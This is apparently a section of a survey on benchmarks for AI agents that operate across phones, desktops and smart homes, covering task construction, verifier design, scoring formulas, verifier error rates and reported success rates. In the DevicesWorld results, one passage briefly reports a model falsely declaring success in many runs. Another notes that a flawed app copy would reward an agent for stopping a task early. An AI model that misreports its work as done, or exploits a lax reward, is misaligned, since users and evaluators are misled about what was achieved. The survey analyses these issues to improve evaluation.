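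The pipeline then creates the files, such as spreadsheets, PDFs, audio recordings and code projects. The language model specifies their content and structure, and ordinary programs generate them in formats that the intended applications can open. The pipeline also produces the setup, verifiers and cleanup for the task. Programs check the file paths and formats, and check whether the verifiers cover the required results.

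Li and colleagues add live tests for interactions affected by conditions on the running devices. The verifiers must accept the intended result and reject a missing or wrong one. In the running example, a useful wrong result to test would be a form with the right code but another contact's number. When a test fails, Li and colleagues repair the faulty part and retest, and they exclude tasks that fail repeatedly.

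This pipeline, some specialised task-building programs and manual writing together produced 6,140 finished tasks. The tests for wrong results make the procedure stricter than JarvisGUI's, at least for the tasks that received them. But Li and colleagues don't report how many candidates they discarded or what share of finished tasks a human inspector found correct, so there is less evidence about the quality of these instructions than about JarvisGUI's 150.

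### Composed tasks and handwritten ones

Shen and colleagues had 30 computer science graduate students write the 300 tasks in OS-Omni. The students spent about 2,400 hours on this over two months, plus 400 hours on double-checking, or more than nine hours per task. A second annotator checked each instruction for ambiguities. The team also compared the expected number of steps across platforms, and tested that the verifier accepted a known solution and rejected typical failures.

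At the same rate, DevicesWorld's 6,140 tasks would take one person about 57,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. They would probably take less time each, because OS-Omni's tasks are unusually long. Still, the time needed per task helps explain why OS-Omni has only 12 cross-device tasks.

Composition takes much less work, but the instructions can be stilted. One example is the JarvisGUI task that sends a file of differences to the phone and back. One of the two files compared contains only "123", the file of differences is named tmp_fc578eb3.txt on the phone, and the agent adds the line "Hello GUI Agent" to it there. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting this done. JarvisGUI includes only tasks that the language model gave full marks for realism, so this filter seems better at removing impossible tasks than pointless ones.

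A more serious objection is that such instructions give the agent much of the plan. They list the steps in order, usually with the device and the exact file path. A person with the spreadsheet from the worked example would more likely say, "Tell Ben what everything on Anna's list costs." The agent would then have to find the list and decide where to add up the costs.

Guo and colleagues provide some evidence of how much planning help matters. They gave phone agents the same tasks either as one instruction or as subtasks the researchers had separated by hand. M3A, an agent based on GPT-4o, completed 57% of the whole tasks and 80% of the separated ones. UI-TARS, a much smaller model trained to operate interfaces, went from 11% to 60%. Planning help alone doesn't account for these gains, because in the separated version the agents also had help carrying information between subtasks.

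The simple concatenations give a cleaner comparison because no information has to pass from one subtask to the next. Separating the subtasks raised M3A's success on them from 55% to 70% and UI-TARS's from 10% to 45%. These percentages are consistent with a set of about 20 tasks, so M3A's gain would be only three tasks. JarvisGUI's instructions probably help less than separation does, since the agent gets all the steps at once and must keep track of its own progress.

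JarvisGUI is still hard for agents even though its instructions are explicit. No agent that Chen and colleagues tested completed more than one of the 50 cross-platform tasks with dependencies. Composed tasks can therefore still be used to test whether an agent can carry out a given plan across devices. But they are a poor test of whether it can work out which devices a request needs, and this weakness will matter more as agents get better at following the steps.

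Simply rewriting the instructions in a more natural style wouldn't solve the problem. JarvisGUI has verifiers for every subtask, so in the worked example one of them would look for total.txt on the desktop. If the instruction only asked the agent to tell Ben the total, an agent could add up the costs on the phone, send Ben the right number and still fail. The file would be the kind of hidden requirement that Li and colleagues warn against. A more natural instruction needs verifiers that check only what the user asked for, and a reason the agent can't do everything on one device.

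One solution is to put part of the request on a device, as CRAB's dark-mode task does. Designers can also combine tasks so that one part determines what the agent should do in another. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds phone apps from recordings of real use and joins pairs of them for test tasks. Something the agent sees in the first app affects its work in the second, and the result changes its final action in the first. These tasks stay on a phone, but a designer could use the same pattern for a phone and a desktop.

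## How the reward function decides whether the task is done

The simplest reward function counts a run as successful only if every required condition on every device holds at the end. In the verification-code task, the run fails unless the submitted form contains both the right code and the right contact's number.

Li and colleagues write the verdict in DevicesWorld as

$$(y, \rho) = \mathcal{V}(s^T, Z^T),$$

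where $s^T$ is the joint state of all devices after the last step and $Z^T$ is whatever files and other results the agent created or changed. The number $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\rho$ is a partial score between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues use the same strict rule for composed tasks in JarvisGUI. If $U$ is the set of subtasks and $\Phi_u$ the set of verifiers for subtask $u$, a run succeeds if and only if

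$$\phi(s_{\text{final}}) = 1 \quad \text{for every } u \in U \text{ and every } \phi \in \Phi_u.$$

Most verifiers read a result where the device stores it. In DevicesWorld, they check files and browser states on Linux, messages, contacts, calendars and notes on Android, and appliances and scheduled operations in the home. When a request is impossible, they check that the agent reported the problem, because otherwise an agent that did nothing could pass. CRAB's phone verifiers instead read the layout of the current screen. On the desktop, some of its verifiers compare images or recognise text, for example to check that a slide contains the right picture. A check of the current screen must run while the right screen is open.

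Some older benchmarks don't look at the result at all and compare the agent's actions with a recorded correct sequence. Xu and colleagues object that real tasks often have several correct routes. The verification-code task shows how many there can be. The agent has to open the messages, tap the right one and type the code, in that order. It also has to open the contacts, tap the right name and type the number, in that order. But it can interleave the two series however it likes before it clicks the submit button, which gives

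$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

correct orders for the same seven actions. A reference sequence matches one of them, while a check of the submitted form accepts all 20.

However, the all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for progress. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one agent downloads an installer but fails to install the application, and another never looks for the installer. Both get zero. If a benchmark is so hard that almost every run gets zero, its success rate is little help in judging which agent is closer to being useful.

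### Checkpoints in a graph

To measure progress, Xu and colleagues divide each subtask in CRAB into checkpoints, which are intermediate states that the agent must reach. Each checkpoint $v$ has a yes-or-no function $b_v(s)$ that returns 1 if the current state $s$ satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Arrows between checkpoints show which must come first. When a task consists of several subtasks, their checkpoint graphs are linked in the same way as the subtasks themselves. Scoring then works as follows:

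1. At the start, every checkpoint without an incoming arrow is active.
2. After each action by the agent, the evaluator reads the state of the environments and checks all active checkpoints.
3. If a checkpoint's condition holds, the evaluator marks it as complete.
4. A checkpoint becomes active once all the checkpoints that must precede it are complete. The evaluator checks it immediately, so a single action can complete several checkpoints in a row.
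5. The run is a success if every checkpoint is complete.

The dark-mode task from CRAB has three checkpoints in sequence. The Tasks app must be open on the phone, the Settings window must be in front on the desktop, and the desktop's colour scheme must be dark. The subtask of editing a file in Vim has four: a terminal is in front, Vim is running, Vim is no longer running, and the file has the right content. Since Vim can't be running and closed at the same time, the evaluator has to keep checkpoints marked as complete after their conditions stop holding.

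Xu and colleagues describe the method as flexible because it checks states rather than particular actions, but how flexible it is depends on the choice of checkpoints. If an agent switched Ubuntu to dark mode with one typed command and never opened Settings, the second checkpoint would remain incomplete and the third would never become active. Similarly, a single command can make Vim open a file, change it and exit before the evaluator's next check, so the evaluator would never find Vim running. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for professional work across applications, reduces this risk by removing specific actions such as button clicks from its checkpoints.

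### Four conditions, twelve actions

CRAB turns the checkpoints into three measures. If the graph has $N$ checkpoints and the agent completes $C$ of them with $A$ actions and $T$ tokens (the pieces of text or image data that a model processes), then

$$\text{completion ratio } CR = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{execution efficiency} = \frac{CR}{A}, \qquad \text{cost efficiency} = \frac{CR}{T}.$$

JarvisGUI counts whole subtasks. Chen and colleagues define the subtask success rate over a set $\mathcal{T}$ of composed tasks as

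$$SSR = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\text{subtasks passed in } t}{\text{subtasks in } t}.$$

In DevicesWorld, a task $i$ with $K_i$ scored conditions earns a partial score of $1/K_i$ for each condition that holds at the end, and the mean score averages these partial scores over all tasks. A task succeeds only if every required condition holds. The required conditions may differ from the scored ones, which are only those that Li and colleagues enabled for scoring.

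Suppose the user in the verification-code example also wants the form's confirmation number saved as a note on the second phone. The task now has four conditions: the form has the right code, it has the right telephone number, the agent has submitted it, and the note is on the second phone. The agent fills in and submits the form correctly in seven actions, then takes five more to write a correct note on the first phone. It uses 60,000 tokens in total. For this comparison, each condition counts as one checkpoint in CRAB, one subtask in JarvisGUI and one scored condition in DevicesWorld.

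| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | all four conditions must hold | 0 |
| Completion ratio (CRAB) | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Execution efficiency (CRAB) | 0.75/12 | 0.0625 |
| Cost efficiency (CRAB) | 0.75/60,000 | 0.0000125 |
| Subtask success rate (JarvisGUI) | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Mean score (DevicesWorld) | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 | 0.75 |

An agent that did nothing would also score zero. The score of 0.75 shows that this agent did some of the work, but not which condition it missed or how much that matters. A user can easily copy a note to another phone, whereas a form with the wrong code may be worthless, yet either mistake lowers the partial score by 0.25. None of the four conditions covers the stray note on the first phone.

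The three scores of 0.75 agree only because the mistake came last. If the agent types the wrong code but gets everything else right, including the note, DevicesWorld's rule still gives 0.75. In CRAB, the code and the number could be separate starting checkpoints, with arrows from both to the submission and from there to the note. The agent then completes only the number checkpoint, because the submission and the note never become active, and the completion ratio is 0.25.

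The choice of conditions matters at least as much. In the dark-mode task, an agent that opens the Tasks app and the Settings window has a completion ratio of two thirds, although the colour scheme has not changed. If only the final colour scheme counted, the agent would score zero. A score of 40% in one benchmark can therefore represent far less useful work than 40% in another.

Execution efficiency is harder to interpret. An agent that finishes the whole task in 16 actions scores $1/16 = 0.0625$, the same as the agent that failed after 12. An agent that meets one condition in three actions and gives up scores $0.25/3 \approx 0.083$, more than either. Because the measure can give higher scores to agents that stop after the easy part, it is useful only for comparing runs with similar completion ratios.

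Cost efficiency has the same flaw, and it also depends on token counts, which Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* are not comparable across models or providers. They recommend reporting the dollar cost per verified success, $C_{\$}/N_{\text{success}}$, where $C_{\$}$ is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones. Giving up early improves this figure only if the agent also completes more tasks for the money.

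Averaging subtask success over many tasks also requires a choice between weighting tasks equally and weighting subtasks equally. If an agent completes both subtasks of one task and none of the six in another, it scores 50% with equal weight per task and 25% with equal weight per subtask. The formula for JarvisGUI's subtask success rate weights tasks equally, but the reported results weight subtasks equally. The best agent's 19.0%, for example, is 84 completed subtasks out of 442. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report imply that JarvisGUI's 50 cross-platform tasks with dependencies contain 217 of the 442 subtasks. These tasks are a third of the composed tasks but have almost half the weight in the overall figure.

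### Results that a later step removes

A check at the end can miss work that the agent did correctly, for instance if one subtask creates a file at step 5 and another moves it at step 9. Chen and colleagues use their filtering model to discard such tasks. This avoids these errors, but it also excludes ordinary requests, such as making a file and then renaming it, or sending a photo and then deleting it.

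Designers can keep some of these tasks by changing what the verifier checks. If the second subtask moves the file, one verifier can check that the file is in the new location with the right content, instead of checking the old location. This doesn't work if the later subtask removes all trace of the earlier one.

CRAB avoids the problem by checking during the run. Its evaluator marks the file's creation as complete after step 5, and the move at step 9 doesn't change that. But this method can also give credit for work that the agent later ruins. If the agent writes the correct note and then accidentally overwrites it, the evaluator apparently doesn't recheck the completed checkpoint, so the run could pass even though the user no longer has the note.

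Wang and colleagues test the verifiers in *Trace2World* for a closely related mistake. When an agent repeats an action, the verdict must depend on the final state, with no extra credit for the best state reached earlier in the run. They also run tests in which the agent does nothing, acts on the wrong object, stops too early or takes a legitimate alternative route. A verifier must reject the wrong object and accept the alternative route.

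Checks during the task and checks at the end work best together. The evaluator can record conditions that matter only at a particular moment, such as Vim running, and then check at the end that everything the user wants to keep is still there. An event log, like the one OS-Omni's imitation shop and bank keep, can also preserve evidence of earlier steps until the final check.

A check of only the final value can miss errors in the steps that led to it. In the Chinese services app Meituan, the first tap on the option to disable quick payment only opens a confirmation. Wang and colleagues used another construction method to build a copy of the app, in which the first tap disabled quick payment. The copy passed a verifier that checked only the final setting. This fault was in the environment, not in an agent's work, but an agent trained in the copy would be rewarded for stopping after one tap,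 which would leave quick payment enabled in the real app.

### Checking the values that pass between applications

In the verification-code task, checking the form also checks that the agent transferred the code between devices, because an agent that never opened the message has practically no chance of typing the right six digits. But when information from one environment only helps the agent choose between two options in another, an agent that ignores it will be right about half the time.

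Wang and colleagues address this in their 100 two-app test tasks, which take the agent from app $A$ to app $B$ and back to $A$. The run succeeds only if the whole joint contract holds:

$$\text{success} = W_A \wedge V_{AB} \wedge W_B \wedge V_{BA} \wedge D_A.$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The conditions $W_A$ and $W_B$ cover the work in each app, $V_{AB}$ and $V_{BA}$ cover the values the agent carries between the apps, and $D_A$ covers the final decision in $A$.

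For example, suppose a user wants a table at a certain restaurant and a taxi there, with the reservation moved to the first slot after the taxi arrives. The agent reserves a table in the restaurant app ($W_A$), enters the restaurant's address as the taxi's destination ($V_{AB}$) and books the taxi ($W_B$). The taxi app shows an arrival time of 19:20. The agent must use this time ($V_{BA}$) to move the reservation to 19:30 ($D_A$). If it books a taxi to the wrong address but happens to choose 19:30, a check of the reservation alone would pass, but the joint contract would fail.

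The contract also excludes tasks that are two separate chores and tasks in which the value passes between the apps without appearing on the screen. To apply it to a phone and a desktop, a designer would need a way to observe the transferred values. This is simple if the agent enters them somewhere and much harder if it only reads them.

### How often verifiers are wrong

A stricter reward function needs more checks, and every check can be wrong. To study such errors, Dong and colleagues examined 150 public runs in July 2026 that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The benchmarks were OSWorld, WebArena and VisualWebArena (websites), WorkArena (business software) and AssistantBench (questions that require searching the open web). None tests work across devices.

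Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, plus 30 where they agreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Verifier rejected a correct result | Task was broken |
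|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The verifier had rejected a correct result in 10.7% of the runs. In one of these, a WebArena agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task required. The task was broken in another 4.7%, so the agent had no fair chance. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Dong and colleagues could not decide a further 3.3% from the available evidence.

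The confidence interval accounts only for sample size, not for disagreement among the judges. On the 104 runs that all four judged, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. These runs were harder than average to judge, so the judges probably agree more on ordinary ones, but the range is still a good reason to read 15.3% as somewhere between 10% and 20%.

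Two other studies found similar errors in OSWorld. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people checked runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. One found 37 correct runs that the scripts had rejected and the other found 35, with 34 in common. In one of these runs, the agent had saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few other names, such as "Huashan Mountain.jpg". In another, the agent had added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C. *VeriCUA* (2026) tests an AI system that explores the environment to verify an agent's work. On OSWorld, this system accepted 28 runs that the official evaluator had marked as failed, and the evaluator was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

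These mistakes mostly come from instructions that allow more results than the designer expected. This can easily happen in cross-device tasks, where an agent may choose a transferred file's name and folder or the format of a copied telephone number. Li and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by testing some verifiers on running devices, but they don't report how often the finished verifiers are wrong. Neither do Xu and colleagues or Chen and colleagues.

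### How errors add up

Suppose a task has $K$ conditions, and each check wrongly rejects a correct result with probability $e$, independently of the others. A single check accepts a correct result with probability $1-e$, and all $K$ do so with probability $(1-e)^K$. A completely correct run therefore fails with probability

$$\varepsilon = 1 - (1-e)^K.$$

With $e = 2\%$ and $K = 5$, as in a contract with five parts, this is $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%. At the same $e$, CRAB's average of 4.2 verifiers per task would give about 8%, and the 11 checkpoints in its largest graph would give about 20%. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has measured $e$ for these benchmarks.

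The 9.6% figure also assumes that the checks' errors are independent. If one misunderstanding about date formats affects all five checks, they tend to fail together, and the probability of rejecting a correct run could be as low as 2%. The probability is highest, at 10%, if the errors never coincide. The 9.6% figure is near the top of this range, so it is a fairly pessimistic estimate for $e = 2\%$.

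Partial scores suffer less. In DevicesWorld, a wrong rejection costs only the share of that one condition, so a correct run would still score 98% on average. In CRAB, it also blocks every later checkpoint that depends on the rejected one. For a chain of five, the expected completion ratio of a correct run is

$$\frac{0.98 + 0.98^2 + 0.98^3 + 0.98^4 + 0.98^5}{5} \approx 94\%.$$

It would be a mistake to apply the audit's 10.7% directly to cross-device benchmarks. That figure is a share of failed runs, whereas $\varepsilon$ is a share of correct runs. If an agent does the task correctly with probability $p$ and the verifiers reject every incorrect run, the share of recorded failures that are really successes is

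$$\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)}.$$

For an agent that is right 60% of the time, with $\varepsilon = 9.6\%$, this share is about 12.6%. For one that is right 15% of the time, it is only 1.7%, so almost all its failures are real. The second agent's measured success rate would fall from 15% to 13.6%. Wrong rejections at this rate therefore can't explain very low scores on cross-device tasks, although they will distort scores more as agents improve.

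### Wrong acceptances

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit does not cover runs that verifiers wrongly accept. Evidence on these is mixed. *Agentic Reward Modeling* reports that a manual check of all the runs accepted by the OSWorld-Verified scripts found no wrong acceptances. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 runs from AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs with verdicts from human annotators. The runs were chosen at random from among the best successful ones, and the expert rejected 8 of them (27%). In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. With only 30 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, but the rejections show that human verdicts also need checking.

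Wrong acceptances matter most when agents are weak. If the verifiers accepted 2% of its incorrect runs, the agent that is right 15% of the time would gain $0.85 \times 2\% = 1.7$ percentage points, slightly more than the 1.4 points it loses through wrong rejections. Its measured success rate would be 15.3%, close to the true rate, but about one in nine of its recorded successes would be false.

Additional conditions make a wrong result less likely to pass. If two parts of a result are wrong and each check has an independent 2% chance of missing its error, the chance that both errors are missed is 0.04%. But additional conditions don't help with a requirement that no verifier covers. For example, JarvisGUI's check for target.pdf ignores the file's contents.

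Checking after every action can also produce wrong acceptances, and a single one is enough to mark the checkpoint as complete. Suppose a text-recognition check has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a screen, and the evaluator repeats it after each of 12 actions. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or about 11%. The true figure is probably lower, since the same screen usually gets the same verdict. But repeated checks also reduce wrong rejections, for instance when a page is still loading during the first check. Repetition has less effect on both kinds of error when a check reads stored files or settings, because its verdict doesn't depend on how the screen looks at that moment.

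## How often agents complete tasks across devices

The best success rates on cross-device tasks range from 6% to 83%, depending on the benchmark. The table shows the best result in each of the four main experiments, counting only tasks that need at least two devices.

| Benchmark | Best system | Cross-device tasks completed | Step limit | Human success on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAB | GPT-4o, as a team of two agents | 4 of 18 (22%) | 15 | no separate figure |
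| DevicesWorld | UFO3 with GPT-5.5 | 25 of probably 200 (12.5%) | 50 | no figure |
| JarvisGUI | HOLO2 with Kimi K2.6 | 6 of 100 (6%) | 50 | no figure |
| OS-Omni | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 300 to 650 | 83% |

Most of these numbers differ from the papers' headline figures because every benchmark except DevicesWorld also includes tasks on a single device. OS-Omni's overall score, for example, mostly reflects the 288 tasks that use only one platform.

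### Early results with 2024 models

Xu and colleagues tested six models on CRAB's 120 tasks: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two open models, Pixtral-12B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B. They ran some models both as single agents and as teams, for 12 setups in all. Each run could last at most 15 turns.

Two GPT-4o agents working together, one planning and the other turning the plans into actions, had the best success rate of any agent setup, completing 18 tasks (15.0%). A single GPT-4o agent completed 17 tasks and had the best completion ratio, meeting 38.01% of a task's checkpoints on average. People completed 75.0% of the tasks, with a completion ratio of 85.1%. Xu and colleagues made sure that a person could do every task, so the human failures probably come from mistakes, unfamiliar software and checkpoints that reject valid ways of doing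 a task.

The GPT-4o team completed four of the 18 cross-device tasks, and the single GPT-4o agent completed three. Three other setups with OpenAI models completed one each, and the remaining seven completed none. With so few tasks, the team's true success rate on this kind of work could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

Xu and colleagues' project website shows a single GPT-4o agent doing a cross-device task. The agent reads the day's appointments from the phone's calendar, then writes them as a checklist in a file on the Ubuntu desktop.

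Partial scores on the cross-device tasks were much higher than success rates. A single GPT-4 Turbo agent had the best completion ratio, meeting an average of 52.6% of the checkpoints in each task, but it finished only one task, the one about dark mode.

The limit of 15 turns may well have also lowered scores. The single GPT-4o agent reached it in 56% of all its runs.

### Low scores from stronger models

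In July 2026, Li and colleagues published results for five systems on DevicesWorld, where every task needs more than one device. Four were models that controlled the devices directly. The fifth was UFO3, which divides a request among agents for the different devices and used GPT-5.5 as its model in this test. Each run could last up to 50 steps.

| System | Success rate | Mean score | Runs that hit a limit |
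|---|---|---|---|
| UFO3 with GPT-5.5 | 12.5% | 0.212 | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 0.262 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 0.252 | 33.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 0.213 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 0.201 | 56.0% |

Li and colleagues do not state how many of the 6,140 tasks they selected for their fixed set, but the number was very probably 200. All ten percentages in the table are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 tasks. More precise figures in the paper also fit that number. With 200 tasks, GPT-5.5 would have wrongly declared success in 132 runs, and the 19.7% of these that Li and colleagues attribute to one cause would be 26 runs.

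If the number is right, only six tasks separate the best system from the worst. UFO3's true success rate could plausibly be from 9% to 18%, and Qwen3.7-Plus's from 6% to 14%, so the order could easily change with another set of tasks. Li and colleagues also put little weight on the ranking and mainly conclude that all five systems usually fail.

The mean scores are another reason not to call UFO3 the winner. UFO3 finished one more task than GPT-5.5, but if completed tasks earn full marks, it averaged only about 0.10 on the tasks it failed, compared with about 0.16 for GPT-5.5.

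GPT-5.5 stopped on its own with the task incomplete in 66% of its runs, so a longer limit could have raised its success rate to at most 34%. Qwen3.7-Plus might have gained more from extra steps, since more than half its runs hit a limit.

None of the five systems completed a task that combined a phone, a Linux desktop and the smart home. Li and colleagues do not say how many such tasks they included, so it is unclear how much this result shows about the systems' ability. If there were 20, a system with a true success rate of 12% would fail all of them about 8% of the time. Bad luck is less likely to explain failure by all five systems than by one, but their results are not fully independent, because they attempted the same tasks and two of them used the same model.

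The 12.5% is also not an estimate for the whole collection, because Li and colleagues chose tasks to cover the main combinations of devices and difficulty levels, and favored those with natural instructions and reliable verification. They report no human success rate, so it is unclear how many of the tasks a person would complete within 50 steps.

### From single tasks to composed ones

In JarvisGUI, Chen and colleagues pair a planning model with a grounding model, which finds where on the screen to click or perform another action. The main experiment, published in September 2026, used Qwen3-VL-Plus as the planner throughout and compared six open grounding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

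The best grounding model was HOLO2, from the French company H. Chen and colleagues also tested HOLO2 with a newer planner, Kimi K2.6.

| Tasks | HOLO2 with Qwen3-VL-Plus | 95% confidence interval | HOLO2 with Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 basic tasks | 50 (42.4%) | 33.9% to 51.7% | 57 (48.3%) |
| 150 composed tasks | 12 (8.0%) | 4.0% to 12.7% | 17 (11.3%) |

The other five grounding models completed 28.8% to 39.0% of the basic tasks and 1.3% to 7.3% of the composed ones. Chen and colleagues estimated the intervals by bootstrapping, that is, by drawing many random samples from the task results, with replacement, and calculating the success rate in each.

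The paper reports no confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6, but a standard formula gives a range of about 7% to 17% for its completion rate on composed tasks. This overlaps with the interval for Qwen3-VL-Plus, so Kimi K2.6's lead of five tasks is only weak evidence that it is the better planner for this work. A third planner, Llama 4 Maverick, scored close to zero because it often failed to write its actions in the required format.

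A third of the composed tasks stay on one platform, so the 8.0% success rate does not measure cross-device work alone. Only 4 of the 12 completed tasks involved more than one device, compared with 6 of 17 for Kimi K2.6.

The fall from 42.4% to 8.0% looks dramatic, but multiplication alone could produce it. A composed task has on average $442/150 \approx 2.95$ subtasks. If an agent completed each one with the same probability as a basic task, independently of the others, its success rate on a task of average length would be

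$$0.424^{2.95} \approx 8.0\%.$$

The same calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives 11.7%, very close to the measured 11.3%.

But the close match is partly a coincidence. With Qwen3-VL-Plus as the planner, HOLO2 completed only 84 of the 442 subtasks, or 19.0% (confidence interval 14.8% to 23.6%). If it had matched its success rates for basic tasks on each platform, it would have completed about 157, even if every file transfer had failed. The agent therefore did worse on subtasks within a longer task than on similar tasks alone. Whole-task success still reached 8.0% because the completed subtasks were concentrated in the same runs.

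The step limit may explain some of the failed subtasks. A basic task can take a person up to 20 steps, so three of that length would need 60, more than the 50 allowed for the whole run. A failed subtask can also make later ones impossible, for instance when a file never reaches the device where the agent should edit it.

Chen and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and they report no human success rate. Their results cover one group of models in a two-part agent and are a poor guide to the best agents available in September 2026.

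### Human-level success on twelve tasks

The highest scores come from OS-Omni, which Shen and colleagues released in November 2026. They tested nine models on its 300 tasks, with up to 300 steps for a task on one platform. By default, a model saw the current screenshot plus its three most recent steps and their screenshots.

The headline scores are 68.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 77.3% for people. Each is the average of seven success rates, one for each of the six platforms and one for the cross-device tasks. Each platform has 48 tasks and the cross-device group has 12, so a cross-device task counts four times as much as any other. If every task counts equally, the scores are 66.7% and 76.5%, and GPT-6-Astra takes first place among the models, with 201 tasks completed to Claude Opus 5.5's 200.

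The next table separates the 12 cross-device tasks from the rest. Each pairs an Android phone with a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, so for comparison the third column gives each model's success rate on the 144 tasks that use only one of these three platforms.

| | Cross-device tasks (12) | Windows, Ubuntu or Android alone (144) | All tasks (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 76.4% | 66.7% |
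| GPT-6-Astra | 58.3% | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.0% | 73.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.3% | 42.4% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.0% | 14.6% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 16.7% | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 9B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten of the 12 cross-device tasks, matching the human success rate, and GPT-6-Astra completed seven. Shen and colleagues conclude that these tasks "separate the strongest model from the rest", but advise caution because each task is worth 8.3 percentage points. Their caution is more convincing than their conclusion because the difference between the two models may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%, and GPT-6-Astra's anywhere from 32% to 81%.

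For the human figure, Shen and colleagues recruited people with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before. People who use the applications every day would probably do better, so a model that matches this group has not necessarily reached the level of a skilled user.

Still, even the lower end of the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is far above the rates in the other three experiments. The tasks are also long, since each involves work on both devices and a transfer in each direction. At least one model can therefore complete long cross-device tasks more than half the time when both devices share a screen and the model can take several hundred steps.

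The 300-step limit probably matters, because it gives a model plenty of room to notice a failed attempt and try again. Shen and colleagues timed people on five operating systems and found that they needed an average of 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task, so the limit is more than four times the average number of steps a person needed.

### Whether a second device makes a task harder

Three of the benchmarks include both single-device and cross-device tasks, so agents' success rates on the two can be compared. The results are mixed. In OS-Omni, five of the nine models had lower success rates on the cross-device tasks than on the same platforms separately. Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max did better on the cross-device tasks, as did people, and the two smallest Qwen models completed no tasks of either kind.

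In CRAB, Ubuntu desktop tasks were harder than tasks that combined desktop and phone. The GPT-4o team completed 9.6% of the Ubuntu tasks, 24.1% of the Android tasks and 22.2% of the cross-device tasks. The single GPT-4o agent's completion ratios for the same three groups were 30.8%, 47.9% and 51.2%. In JarvisGUI, by contrast, HOLO2 with Kimi K2.6 as planner completed 22% of the composed tasks on one platform and 6% of those that crossed platforms.

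None of these comparisons holds the work constant. A cross-device task may involve two easy operations, such as reading a note and changing a setting, while a desktop task may involve difficult image editing. The comparisons show that two-device tasks aren't always harder than single-device ones, but not how much harder the same work becomes when it spans two devices.

### Why the results don't form a ranking or a trend

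In order of publication, the best cross-device success rates are 22%, 12.5%, 6% and 83%. The rates fell for two years and then rose almost fourteenfold in two months, probably because the experiments measured different things rather than because agents got worse and then much better.

No model appears in more than one of the four experiments, so they have no common reference point. A paper's date is also a poor guide to the strength of the models tested. Chen and colleagues published after Li and colleagues but tested much smaller grounding models and a different kind of agent.

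The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and interfaces, including how an agent moves data between devices, so an agent may fail at an operation in one benchmark that another never requires.

The step limits also use different units. In OS-Omni, one step on a desktop can be a short program that clicks a spreadsheet cell, types a formula and presses Enter. In JarvisGUI, the planner must choose one action at a time, so the same work takes three steps. The gap between the 50-step and 300-step limits is therefore larger than it looks.

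Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable even as percentages of the human success rate. Across all tasks, the best CRAB setup reached 20% of the human rate and the best OS-Omni model reached 88%, but different people attempted different tasks in the two experiments. DevicesWorld and JarvisGUI have no human success rate for comparison.

Testing new models on an old benchmark would give better evidence of progress, but as of August 2026, Xu and colleagues' public leaderboard for CRAB had no entry later than October 2024. The best success rate listed is 14.17%, because the leaderboard omits the teams of agents. CRAB's scores therefore record what 2024 models could do in 15 turns and can't be used to judge current ones.

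The DevicesWorld results are also dated, though less so. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and by November Shen and colleagues were testing newer models from all three companies. The newer models would probably complete more than 12.5% of the DevicesWorld tasks, but their OS-Omni scores don't show how many more. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the fixed DevicesWorld set with limits of 50 and 300 steps would help to separate the effect of a better model from that of a higher step limit.

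## Tasks across several applications on one machine

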